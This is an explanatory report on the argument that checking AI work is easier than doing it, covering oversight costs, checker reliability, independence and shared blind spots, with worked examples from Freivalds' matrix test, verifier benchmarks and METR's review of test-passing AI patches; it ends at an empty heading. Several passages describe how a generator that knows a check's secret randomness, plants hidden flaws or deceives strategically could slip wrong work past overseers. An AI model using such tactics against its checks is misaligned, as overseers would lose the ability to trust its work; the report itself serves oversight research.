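# Cost, reliability and independence in the argument that checking AI work is easier than doing it

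## What does "checking is easier than doing" mean, and what rests on it?

The asymmetry argument is the claim that people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves because checking work is easier than producing it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If the same is true of software, mathematical proofs and scientific research, then a person, or a weaker AI system that people already trust, can review what a stronger system produces, keep the good work and throw out the rest. Research on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to judge unaided, relies heavily on this idea.

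"Easier" can mean that the check takes less effort than the work did, that the checker reaches the right verdict, or that the checker does not share the blind spots of whoever did the work. A check can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a reviewer who approves everything after a glance spends little effort but catches no errors.

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

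1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. So an overseer can afford to check work that they could not have produced themselves, or not in the time available.
3. The overseer's verdicts are right often enough to act on.
4. The verdicts stay right on the work of the particular system under oversight, including the kinds of mistakes that this system tends to make.
5. So a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI.

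People who give the argument in one sentence go straight from 1 to 5. Premise 2 follows from premise 1, at least if "easier" means "takes much less work", but premises 3 and 4 need their own evidence.

### Who relies on the argument, and who disputes it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and careful statement of this idea. It proposes training a model to predict a user's judgments of the outcomes of an AI agent's behavior, then training the agent to score well by that model. The plan assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. The paper explains "easier" in terms of labor, effort or the number of insights required, all of which are costs, perhaps by analogy with computational complexity theory. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, it notes, because judging a one-word answer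 may mean working through the whole problem. It argues that if the user also asks for an explanation, evaluation usually becomes easier again.

The ambitious part of the plan is its recursive step. People train an agent on tasks they can judge, then use it to help them judge the next agent on harder tasks. Jan Leike gave the example of a language model that writes a whole code base in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). A person would struggle to find every bug, but if another model points to a line and supplies an input that makes it misbehave, the person can confirm the bug quickly. Leike conceded that it is hard to know when to trust the assisting model.

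Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, had made the general case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). His evidence ranged from spectator sports to smartphones, and his best numbers concern peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend three hours each, or 12 in total. Review committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is strong evidence that checking takes less labor, about an eightieth as much in this case. It is weaker evidence that checking is accurate, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time, and shared prejudices also produce agreement. Leike limited his own conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

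He also warned about work designed to fool the checker. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the source of randomness during training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run code before reading it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes the broadest version of the claim. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he replies to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that humans could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano writes that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He adds that this point is not part of his central hopes for alignment, which others tend to leave out when they cite him.

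John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traced the intuition that checking is easier than doing to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts believe the answer is no. But NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so finding that verifying is easier than solving within NP is poor evidence about problems outside it, such as choosing a fridge or a research plan.

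Wentworth expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and he then has to work out why. Buyers miss such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way. He thinks a single property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify is enough to block the plan, and one of his candidates is whether a system is strategically deceptive.

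Researchers on Christiano's side reply that this is an objection to the claim that checking is easy, whereas their claim is only that checking is easier than generating. A buyer may well miss what is wrong with a chair and still find it far easier to judge chairs than to build a better one. Similarly, if a proof takes a year to write and a month of hard, error-prone work to referee, checking it is easier than writing it but still not easy.

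The reply is right, and it supports Christiano's claim, but it does not justify the step from that claim to oversight. An overseer who checks work with a tenth of the effort needed to do it can still miss a flaw. Much of the dispute seems to come from the two sides caring about different properties. Christiano's claim is mainly about effort, while Wentworth is concerned with accuracy, because his examples are flaws that the buyer does not know to look for. Leike's view is somewhere in the middle. He has said that people will probably accept at least one bad alignment proposal, and he has more hope for people who check with the help of AI.

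By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than ever. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", after making them the focus of scalable oversight research for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks, but still expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment is their own field.

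### Cost, reliability and independence

In this report, the *generator* is the person, program or model that produces the work, and the *checker* is the one that accepts or rejects it. *Checking cost* is the time, computation or money needed to reach one verdict, including whatever someone spent beforehand to make the check possible. For example, an examiner with an answer key marks quickly, but the checking cost includes the time someone spent writing the key.

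*Reliability* is how often the checker's verdicts are right. Measuring it takes two numbers: the *false acceptance rate*, which is the share of wrong work that the checker accepts, and the *false rejection rate*, which is the share of correct work that it rejects. (Papers often call these the false positive and false negative rates.) If a checker accepts 10 of 100 wrong programs and rejects 30 of 100 correct ones, its false acceptance rate is 10% and its false rejection rate is 30%. Either rate alone means little, since a checker that rejects everything never accepts a mistake. A false rejection often leads only to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance puts bad work into use.

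*Independence* means that the checker is no more likely to miss an error because this generator made it. A programmer might read "18 or over" in a specification as "over 18", write the program, and then write the tests from the same misreading. The tests run in a second and may catch every typing error, but they will always miss this bug. Someone else reading the specification would have a fair chance of catching it. The programmer and the tests have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that the generator tends to make and the checker tends to miss. In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, a reader argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that automated research by one model or a few closely related ones would lose that protection.

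### One test that has all three

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a test in 1977 that shows all three properties at once. Someone hands over three n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) and claims that C = AB. The obvious way to check is to multiply A by B again, which by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' checker does this instead:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a vector r, a column of n entries that are each 0 or 1.
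2. Compute Br, and then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept if the two results match, and reject otherwise.

Each round of the check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), which takes about 3n² multiplications. At n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications, compared with 1 billion to multiply the two matrices by the standard method.

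In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, so the false rejection rate is zero. A wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2. The University of Washington's *lecture 13* proves this bound as follows. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The round passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is that nonzero number times r<sub>j</sub>, plus terms that do not involve r<sub>j</sub>. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of r<sub>j</sub> makes this sum zero. So at least half of all possible vectors r expose the error.

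Each round uses fresh coin flips, so the chances of a wrong product passing each round multiply together. The chance that it passes all 20 rounds is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The whole check takes 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the number needed to compute the product by the schoolbook method.

The bound is also the same for every generator, whether a careless student, a faulty chip or a deceptive language model, because the proof assumes only that C is wrong and that the generator committed to it before the random vector was drawn. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the test to a product supplied by a language model. The matrices stay fixed and each round draws a fresh vector, so the bound of 1/2 holds whatever strategy the model adopts.

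The guarantee fails if r is not secret. Suppose the generator knows that r will have a 1 in its first two places. It can add 5 to the first entry of some row of C and subtract 5 from the second, and the errors cancel. Using 20 vectors hardly helps if the generator knows them all, because a row of errors has 1,000 entries to choose and only 20 equations to satisfy, so a huge range of wrong answers are certain to pass every round. The check still takes the same amount of computation and catches honest mistakes as reliably as before, but it is no longer independent of the generator.

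Engineers who use the test take care that the untrusted machine cannot know the random values when it produces its answer. *Slalom* (2018), a method for running neural networks on an untrusted server, keeps these values inside protected hardware that the server cannot read. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) fixes the candidate product before deriving the secret vectors. The savings also depend on randomness. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proved that without it, the cost of checking a product of real matrices grows with n at the same rate as the cost of computing it.

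People carrying out the steps will also make occasional mistakes, so each extra round increases the chance of rejecting a true claim. Zhang and colleagues worked through a case with 20 × 20 matrices, assuming that the reviewer executes each round correctly about 99% of the time and that the language model responds adequately 99% of the time. They wanted a false acceptance rate of at most 5% and a pass rate of at least 90% for true claims. Five is the only number of rounds that meets both targets. Four rounds allow a false acceptance rate of up to 6.5%. Five lower that limit to 3.3% and still guarantee that 91% of true claims pass. With six or more, accumulated mistakes bring the guaranteed pass rate for true claims below 90%.

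### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei used the asymmetry differently in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability into five conditions, which correspond to the properties above as follows.

| Wei's condition | What it asks for | Property |
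|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Needed before reliability means anything |
| Fast to verify | A verdict within seconds | Checking cost |
| Scalable to verify | The checker can handle many solutions at once | Checking cost |
| Low noise | Verdicts track the quality of solutions closely | Reliability |
| Continuous reward | The checker can rank solutions to the same problem | None of the three; it helps training |

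Wei's account leaves out independence. This does no harm for many of his examples, since the rules of sudoku and the answer key to a competition problem come from someone other than the solver. His largest example is less convincing. He wrote that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but may not be able to tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

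A checker can have low noise without its errors being independent of the generator's. Suppose two checkers are equally noisy, each passing 1% of the wrong solutions in a large test set. The first errs at random. The second catches every wrong solution except those with one particular flaw, which it always passes. A generator that often produces that flaw will get it past the first checker 1% of the time and past the second every time.

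So whether premise 1 of the asymmetry argument is true depends on what "easier" means, and each meaning supports a different later premise. Low checking cost supports premise 2, that the overseer has the resources to check. Reliability supports premise 3, that the verdicts are good enough to act on. Premise 4, that the verdicts remain good enough for this generator's mistakes, needs independence, and so does the recursive plan in which AI assistants help people judge the next AI. An assistant with the same blind spots as the system it reviews may still save its user a lot of time, but it won't help the user catch the errors those blind spots hide.

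## When is checking cheaper than producing the work?

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a *certificate*, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. The checker confirms that the grid keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once.

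The definition doesn't limit how hard the certificates are to find. For example, every known method of solving sudoku can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

Prime numbers also have certificates, though less obvious ones. To prove that 101 is prime, a generator can send the number 2 and the prime factors of 100, which are 2 and 5. The checker then divides three powers of 2 by 101. The first, 2¹⁰⁰, leaves a remainder of 1. The other two, 2⁵⁰ and 2²⁰, have exponents equal to 100 divided by each prime factor, and they leave 100 and 95. A theorem guarantees that only a prime gives 1 for the first power and something else for the others. For a prime p with hundreds of digits, the generator may struggle to factor p − 1, but the checker only has to multiply and take remainders, using further certificates to confirm that any large factors are prime.

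It is harder to check that a problem has no solution than to check that it has one. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that you can prove a solution exists by finding one, but if you find none, you may not have looked hard enough. Some problems have certificates that no solution exists, but many have no known short ones. This matters for oversight because a working attack proves that code has a security hole, while showing that it has none means ruling out every possible attack.

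### Programs that halt

Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth gives the counterexample of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, since one line that prints a word and then stops is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program halts.

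Paul Christiano replied that an overseer does not have to decide every case. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and some philosophical work on what "tall" means, but the overseer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, the overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts.

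Under Christiano's policy, the overseer only needs to recognize the clear cases. For example, to check whether programs halt, the overseer could accept only those with no loops and no recursive calls (functions that call themselves). This rule takes a moment to apply, and every program that passes will halt, but it also rejects nearly all useful software. The policy therefore makes checking easy by allowing a high false rejection rate, which is practical only if the generator can produce a clearer version with reasonable effort.

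Wentworth answered that the generator may be an adversary, looking for work that seems clear but isn't. Christiano expected that somebody else could then point out the trick. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognize the attack fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Another commenter objected that pointing out tricks confirms that problems exist, while the overseer wants to know that none are left. I think the objection is fair, since this is the same difficulty as certifying a "no".

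When a question has a single right answer, checking a submission takes at most slightly more work than answering the question, because the checker can ignore the submission, work out the answer and compare the two. This limit doesn't apply to the task of writing a program that halts, because countless programs are acceptable and writing one doesn't help the checker determine whether a different one halts.

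### Four kinds of cost

Mathematical examples make checking look cheaper than it usually is, because they count only the computation. The full bill has four parts:

- the computation that each verdict takes;
- the human time that each verdict takes;
- the outlay that makes the check possible, such as writing an answer key, a test suite or a formal specification;
- the delay before anyone can observe the outcome.

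When a program can check an answer exactly, checking takes very little computation. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) used algebra problems whose answers a program can check in about a millisecond. Language models spent between 30 seconds and two and a half hours on them, and the longest attempt cost around $5 and was wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes automatic tests that take 0.014 seconds per candidate, about a thousandth of the time a small language model takes to generate it.

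The work of building a check is easy to overlook because someone else has often done it already. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) counts "does this code pass a specific test?" as taking little work to verify and "does this code fulfill its specification?" as taking a lot. Much of the difference is the work of turning the specification into tests, and writing a complete formal specification can take as much work as writing the program. AI can write the checks, but this takes computation. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checkers for the work of AI agents, used about 99.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on 58 tasks, or 1.7 million per task. If F is the work of building a checker and v is the work of running it once, then n verdicts take an average of F/n + v each. If a checker judges only one attempt at its task, building it adds 1.7 million tokens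 to that verdict, but over 1,000 attempts it adds only 1,700 tokens to each.

Delay differs from other obstacles to checking because spending more money often cannot reduce it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, contrast a compiler error, which shows up in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to prove good or bad. A reviewer can judge the investment earlier, but only by forecasting how it will turn out.

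### When the checker is a language model

Checking work with a language model is cheap. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a single grading of a mathematical proof by a small commercial model cost about 2 cents. A more careful procedure, which rewrites the proof in a structured form and checks it block by block, cost about 17 cents. But costs can add up when a model checks an agent's steps as it works. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that adding planning and checking stages to tool-using agents multiplied their token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

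But is the money better spent on checking than on producing more answers? The standard alternative is voting, also known as self-consistency: draw many answers to the same question from a model and take the most common one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computation. If a model writes S solutions and checks each of them V times, and a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, then the total cost, in units of one solution, is

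S(1 + λV).

The trained checkers had λ = 2, meaning each check was allotted twice the length of a solution. Writing 8 solutions and checking each 32 times uses as much compute as writing 8 × (1 + 32 × 2) = 520 solutions, which could be put to a vote instead. Earlier comparisons counted only the compute for solutions, which made checking look about four times as efficient as voting.

| Model, as generator and checker | Questions | Computation to match voting | Computation to beat voting |
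|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH (school competitions) | 8× | 128×, for a 3.8% gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 16× | 256×, nearly doubling the score |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 512×, for a 5.4% gain |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained as a checker | MATH | 4× | 64×, for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16×, for a 2.5% gain |

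With a large enough budget, checking solutions beats voting among them, because voting stops improving. On MATH, it stopped at around 128 solutions, whereas a good checker can pick out a correct answer that only a few samples reached. Checking helped most on hard problems, where it beat voting by up to 30%. Even then, the best use of a larger budget was mostly to write more solutions. Under the power laws that Singhi and colleagues fitted, ten times the budget calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

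In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Checking each solution once with a reasoning model of the same size took over 50% more computation than writing them. Using a small model that outputs a score without written reasoning added 2%.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a more elaborate checker, which breaks a solution into steps and has language models judge each one. It used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, enough to generate about eight solutions at 5,284 tokens each. On graduate-level science questions, when each method answered only 35% of the time, 87.6% of the checker's accepted answers were right, versus 82.9% for voting. The 95% interval for the difference runs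 from −8 to +19 percentage points, so either method could be more accurate. In a diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion used tokens but never reached a judge, because the system failed to put the solution into a valid form.

Some designs use less compute. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained checker scores two answers first, and the generator writes more only if the checker rejects both. With an 8-billion-parameter checker and a 32-billion-parameter generator, this took 75% of the tokens that voting used on AIME 2025. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates that a checker much smaller than its generator can also save more compute than it uses, if it reduces the generator's output enough.

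These comparisons mostly involve models well behind the best of late 2026, and the ratios could change. In the tests by Singhi and colleagues, training a model to check cut the computation it needed by up to 16 times. Voting does badly when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 samples was slightly less accurate than a single sample for one small model on one set of hard science problems. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so nobody can take a majority vote over 500 code bases or research plans. The results give little evidence about whether to check such work, but they do show that a check by a language model can easily take more computation than the work itself.

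### Checking facts

Checking a sudoku solution requires only the rules, which are the same for every puzzle. Checking a factual answer, however, may require the same knowledge as producing it. For example, confirming that Paris is the capital of France requires knowing that fact or having somewhere to look it up.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could tell a correct statement of it from a false one. In every model family, models could recognize facts before they could state them. Recognition also held up better than recall when training moved on to unrelated material. In this experiment, models needed less exposure to a fact to check it than to produce it.

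The same pattern appeared in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. That averages 84%, but guessing would average 50%, so the model was about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect. The ability to produce or check answers did not emerge for events with too little coverage. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy at either task, which suggests that extra computation does little to make up for a missing fact.

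Checking can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker like this would approve an out-of-date report that it would not write itself.

### When the checker is a person

Human time is the cost that matters most to the asymmetry argument, since people are supposed to be the final overseers. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of a human verdict as

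cost = w(S) × t / S,

where S is the reviewer's experience, w(S) is the wage that such experience commands, and t is the time until the outcome reveals itself. Experience lets a reviewer foresee the outcome sooner, but it also costs more. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times as much, each verdict costs 1.5 times as much. The model predicts that firms will deploy AI without checking wherever automation is cheap and the cost of a verdict exceeds what they are willing to pay for it. It also predicts that reviewers will become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior work through which people gain experience.

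The formula is assumed rather than measured, and it seems too pessimistic for some long-running work. It makes cost proportional to delay even if the review takes ten minutes, on the grounds that the reviewer is liable until the outcome is known. That reasoning fits an investor better than someone refereeing a proof.

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work, at a cost of $86. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares such review times with the average of 404 minutes that the tasks take unaided. Reviewing is faster than doing the work, but it still takes 27% as long, far more than the eightieth that Leike estimated for peer review. Even a perfect and instant model could therefore speed up this work by a factor of only 3.7 if an expert reviewed everything.

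Real models do worse, because the expert has to redo whatever fails. If a fraction q of the model's work is usable, and the model's own running time is negligible, the expected time per task is 109 + (1 − q) × 404 minutes. At q = 40%, this is 351 minutes, a saving of 13%. Below q = 27%, it would be quicker to do the work by hand, even though each check takes only about a quarter as long as the task.

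### Cheap checks that miss errors

Reviewers partly choose how long a review takes. Lijo treats reviewing as a search, in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, a 2-minute review catches 33% of errors, a 5-minute review 63% and a 15-minute review 95%. If the task takes 90 minutes by hand, all three reviews take much less time than doing it, but the 2-minute review misses about two-thirds of the errors.

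Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs passed review with a wrong figure. Language models can also check more accurately when they use more computation. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking steps in difficult proofs, one open model's score rose from 60 to 71 out of 100 when its reasoning effort was increased.

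Montgomery and colleagues built a small scoring model that checks solutions for 2% of the cost of writing them, which is about as cheap as a language-model checker gets. Using the model alone to choose among 32 solutions gave correct answers to 60.8% of the AIME 2025 problems, while voting over the same number of solutions without a checker gave 66.6%.

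## How accurate does a checker need to be?

How far a checker's approval can be trusted depends on how often the work is correct, as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 450 of the 500 correct ones and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers it accepts are correct. On harder problems, where the generator is right only 5% of the time, the same checker accepts 45 of the 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 answers it accepts, or 32%, are correct.

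This share is the checker's *precision*. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (one minus the false rejection rate), and f the false acceptance rate. Then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The numerator is the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted. Statisticians call p the *base rate*.

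The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, and t/f is 9 for this checker. Its approval therefore turns even odds into 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 into 9 to 19. The approval is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the hard problems start with much worse odds. The table shows how quickly the demands on the checker grow, with t fixed at 90%.

| Generator's accuracy | Precision if f = 10% | Precision if f = 1% | f needed for 90% precision |
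|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 0.10% |

The same checker's approval is therefore least reliable on the hardest work, which people are also least able to judge for themselves.

The formula assumes that t and f stay the same as the work gets harder, but they often change. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied a language model that judges software fixes and found it more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones. Estimating the model's error rates separately for each problem roughly halved the error in forecasts of how well it would select fixes. So an overseer who measures a checker on easy work and uses it on hard work may have the wrong t and f as well as the wrong p.

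### Drawing answers until one passes

If checking takes little effort, an obvious approach is to keep generating answers until the checker accepts one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave people reason to hope this would work. They had a fairly weak open model attempt real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

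But the tests both checked the code and defined success, so the experiment could not detect wrong code that passed them. If the draws for a given problem are independent, drawing more answers makes it more likely that one will pass, but an answer that passes on the thousandth draw is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Iyengar gives the exact formula. If the generator draws N answers and the user submits a random one of those that pass, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

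precision × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>),

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one answer passes. Take the generator that is right 5% of the time, with the same checker as before. One draw gives a correct submission 4.5% of the time, ten draws 25%, and a hundred draws 32%, which is the ceiling. By then there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the hundred answers is correct. The checker just can't tell it apart from the wrong answers that also passed. The price of a check appears nowhere in the formula, so making checks free would leave the ceiling where it is.

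The exception is a checker that never accepts wrong work. If f = 0, precision is 100% for any generator that is ever right, and more draws can only help. This is why the method suits formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of a proof.

Many checkers output a score, so users can also raise the ceiling by setting a stricter cutoff. Suppose a very high cutoff accepts only 5% of correct answers but just 0.05% of wrong ones. With the generator that is right 5% of the time, precision rises from 32% to 84%, but the average number of draws needed rises from 7 to 336. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the cutoff rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the ratio of t to f at the strictest cutoffs, and that this limit usually can't be inferred from results with few draws. Two checkers may perform identically over the first few draws, yet one may eventually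 reach perfect accuracy while the other stops improving or gets worse.

### Human-written tests as checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the ceiling on real code. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, each with a few human-written tests, and HumanEval+ has the same tasks with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the HumanEval tests as the checker and the HumanEval+ tests as the truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model and counted how many of those that passed the HumanEval tests failed the HumanEval+ tests.

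One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's program converted every number to an integer but still passed, because the original tests contained only integers. Errors like this were more common among the passing programs of weaker models. For some of these models, a program that passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so they could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

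Iyengar reran the comparison with 17 models, but used "false positive rate" to mean the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues used it to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong. This makes the results seem opposed, since the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's passing code is more trustworthy in this example because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them, perhaps because they are closer to being right.

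An overseer therefore can't measure a test suite's false acceptance rate once and reuse it for the next model. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, are easier to adjust because an overseer can reset the cutoff score for passing, while a suite of pass-or-fail tests has no cutoff. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger Llama more often than from the smaller one. After Iyengar reset the cutoffs so that 90% of each Llama's correct answers passed, only 9 did.

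### How many attempts to make

The ceiling implies that extra attempts eventually stop helping. Stroebl and colleagues found that extra attempts can also make results worse if wrong code is penalized. They gave a reward of 1 for submitting a correct program, subtracted a penalty for submitting a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even when the score ignored the computation used. With a penalty of 4, the best number was at most 5 for all four models in their main comparison.

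This may seem odd, given that each draw on a particular problem is as good as the last. The explanation is that the mix of problems changes. Easy problems tend to pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where p is low and precision is therefore low too. A simple model in the paper makes this concrete, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

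| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that a program passing on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

If a wrong program costs C times as much as a correct one is worth, an attempt is worth making only if its precision is above C/(1 + C). When C = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the user should stop after two attempts. When C = 2, it is 67%, and only the first attempt is worth making. When C = 10, it is 91%, and the user should not use this model with these tests.

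The numbers depend on the model. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, precision fell more slowly, so making more attempts helped when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues didn't measure C in any real deployment. It is probably far higher for a bank's login system than for a script someone will run once.

### Work that passes but falls short

HumanEval+ is only a larger set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a more demanding standard, the judgment of people who maintain the software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for unfair tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

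Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency among reviewers. When it resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the AI systems' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests.

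Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing code was broken. The second kind counts as a false acceptance only if the checker was supposed to check for writing quality and conventions. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share rejected could be quite different for current systems.

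Mathematics has a similar problem. The usual automatic check compares the final answer with a key, so it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions step by step. In one, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and arrived at the correct answer. Across three benchmarks, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty.

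Sampling more solutions and picking the best did not remove these cases. The inflation was worst when Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt reached the right answer. That makes sense because each extra attempt is another chance to get lucky. GPT-4o was also not good at spotting the flawed solutions. The study did not cover models trained to reason at length, so it is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. An engineer who only needs the number may not mind the flaws, but someone who wants a proof can't use a flawed solution. The flaws also matter to anyone who uses the check to choose training data.

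### When false rejections matter more

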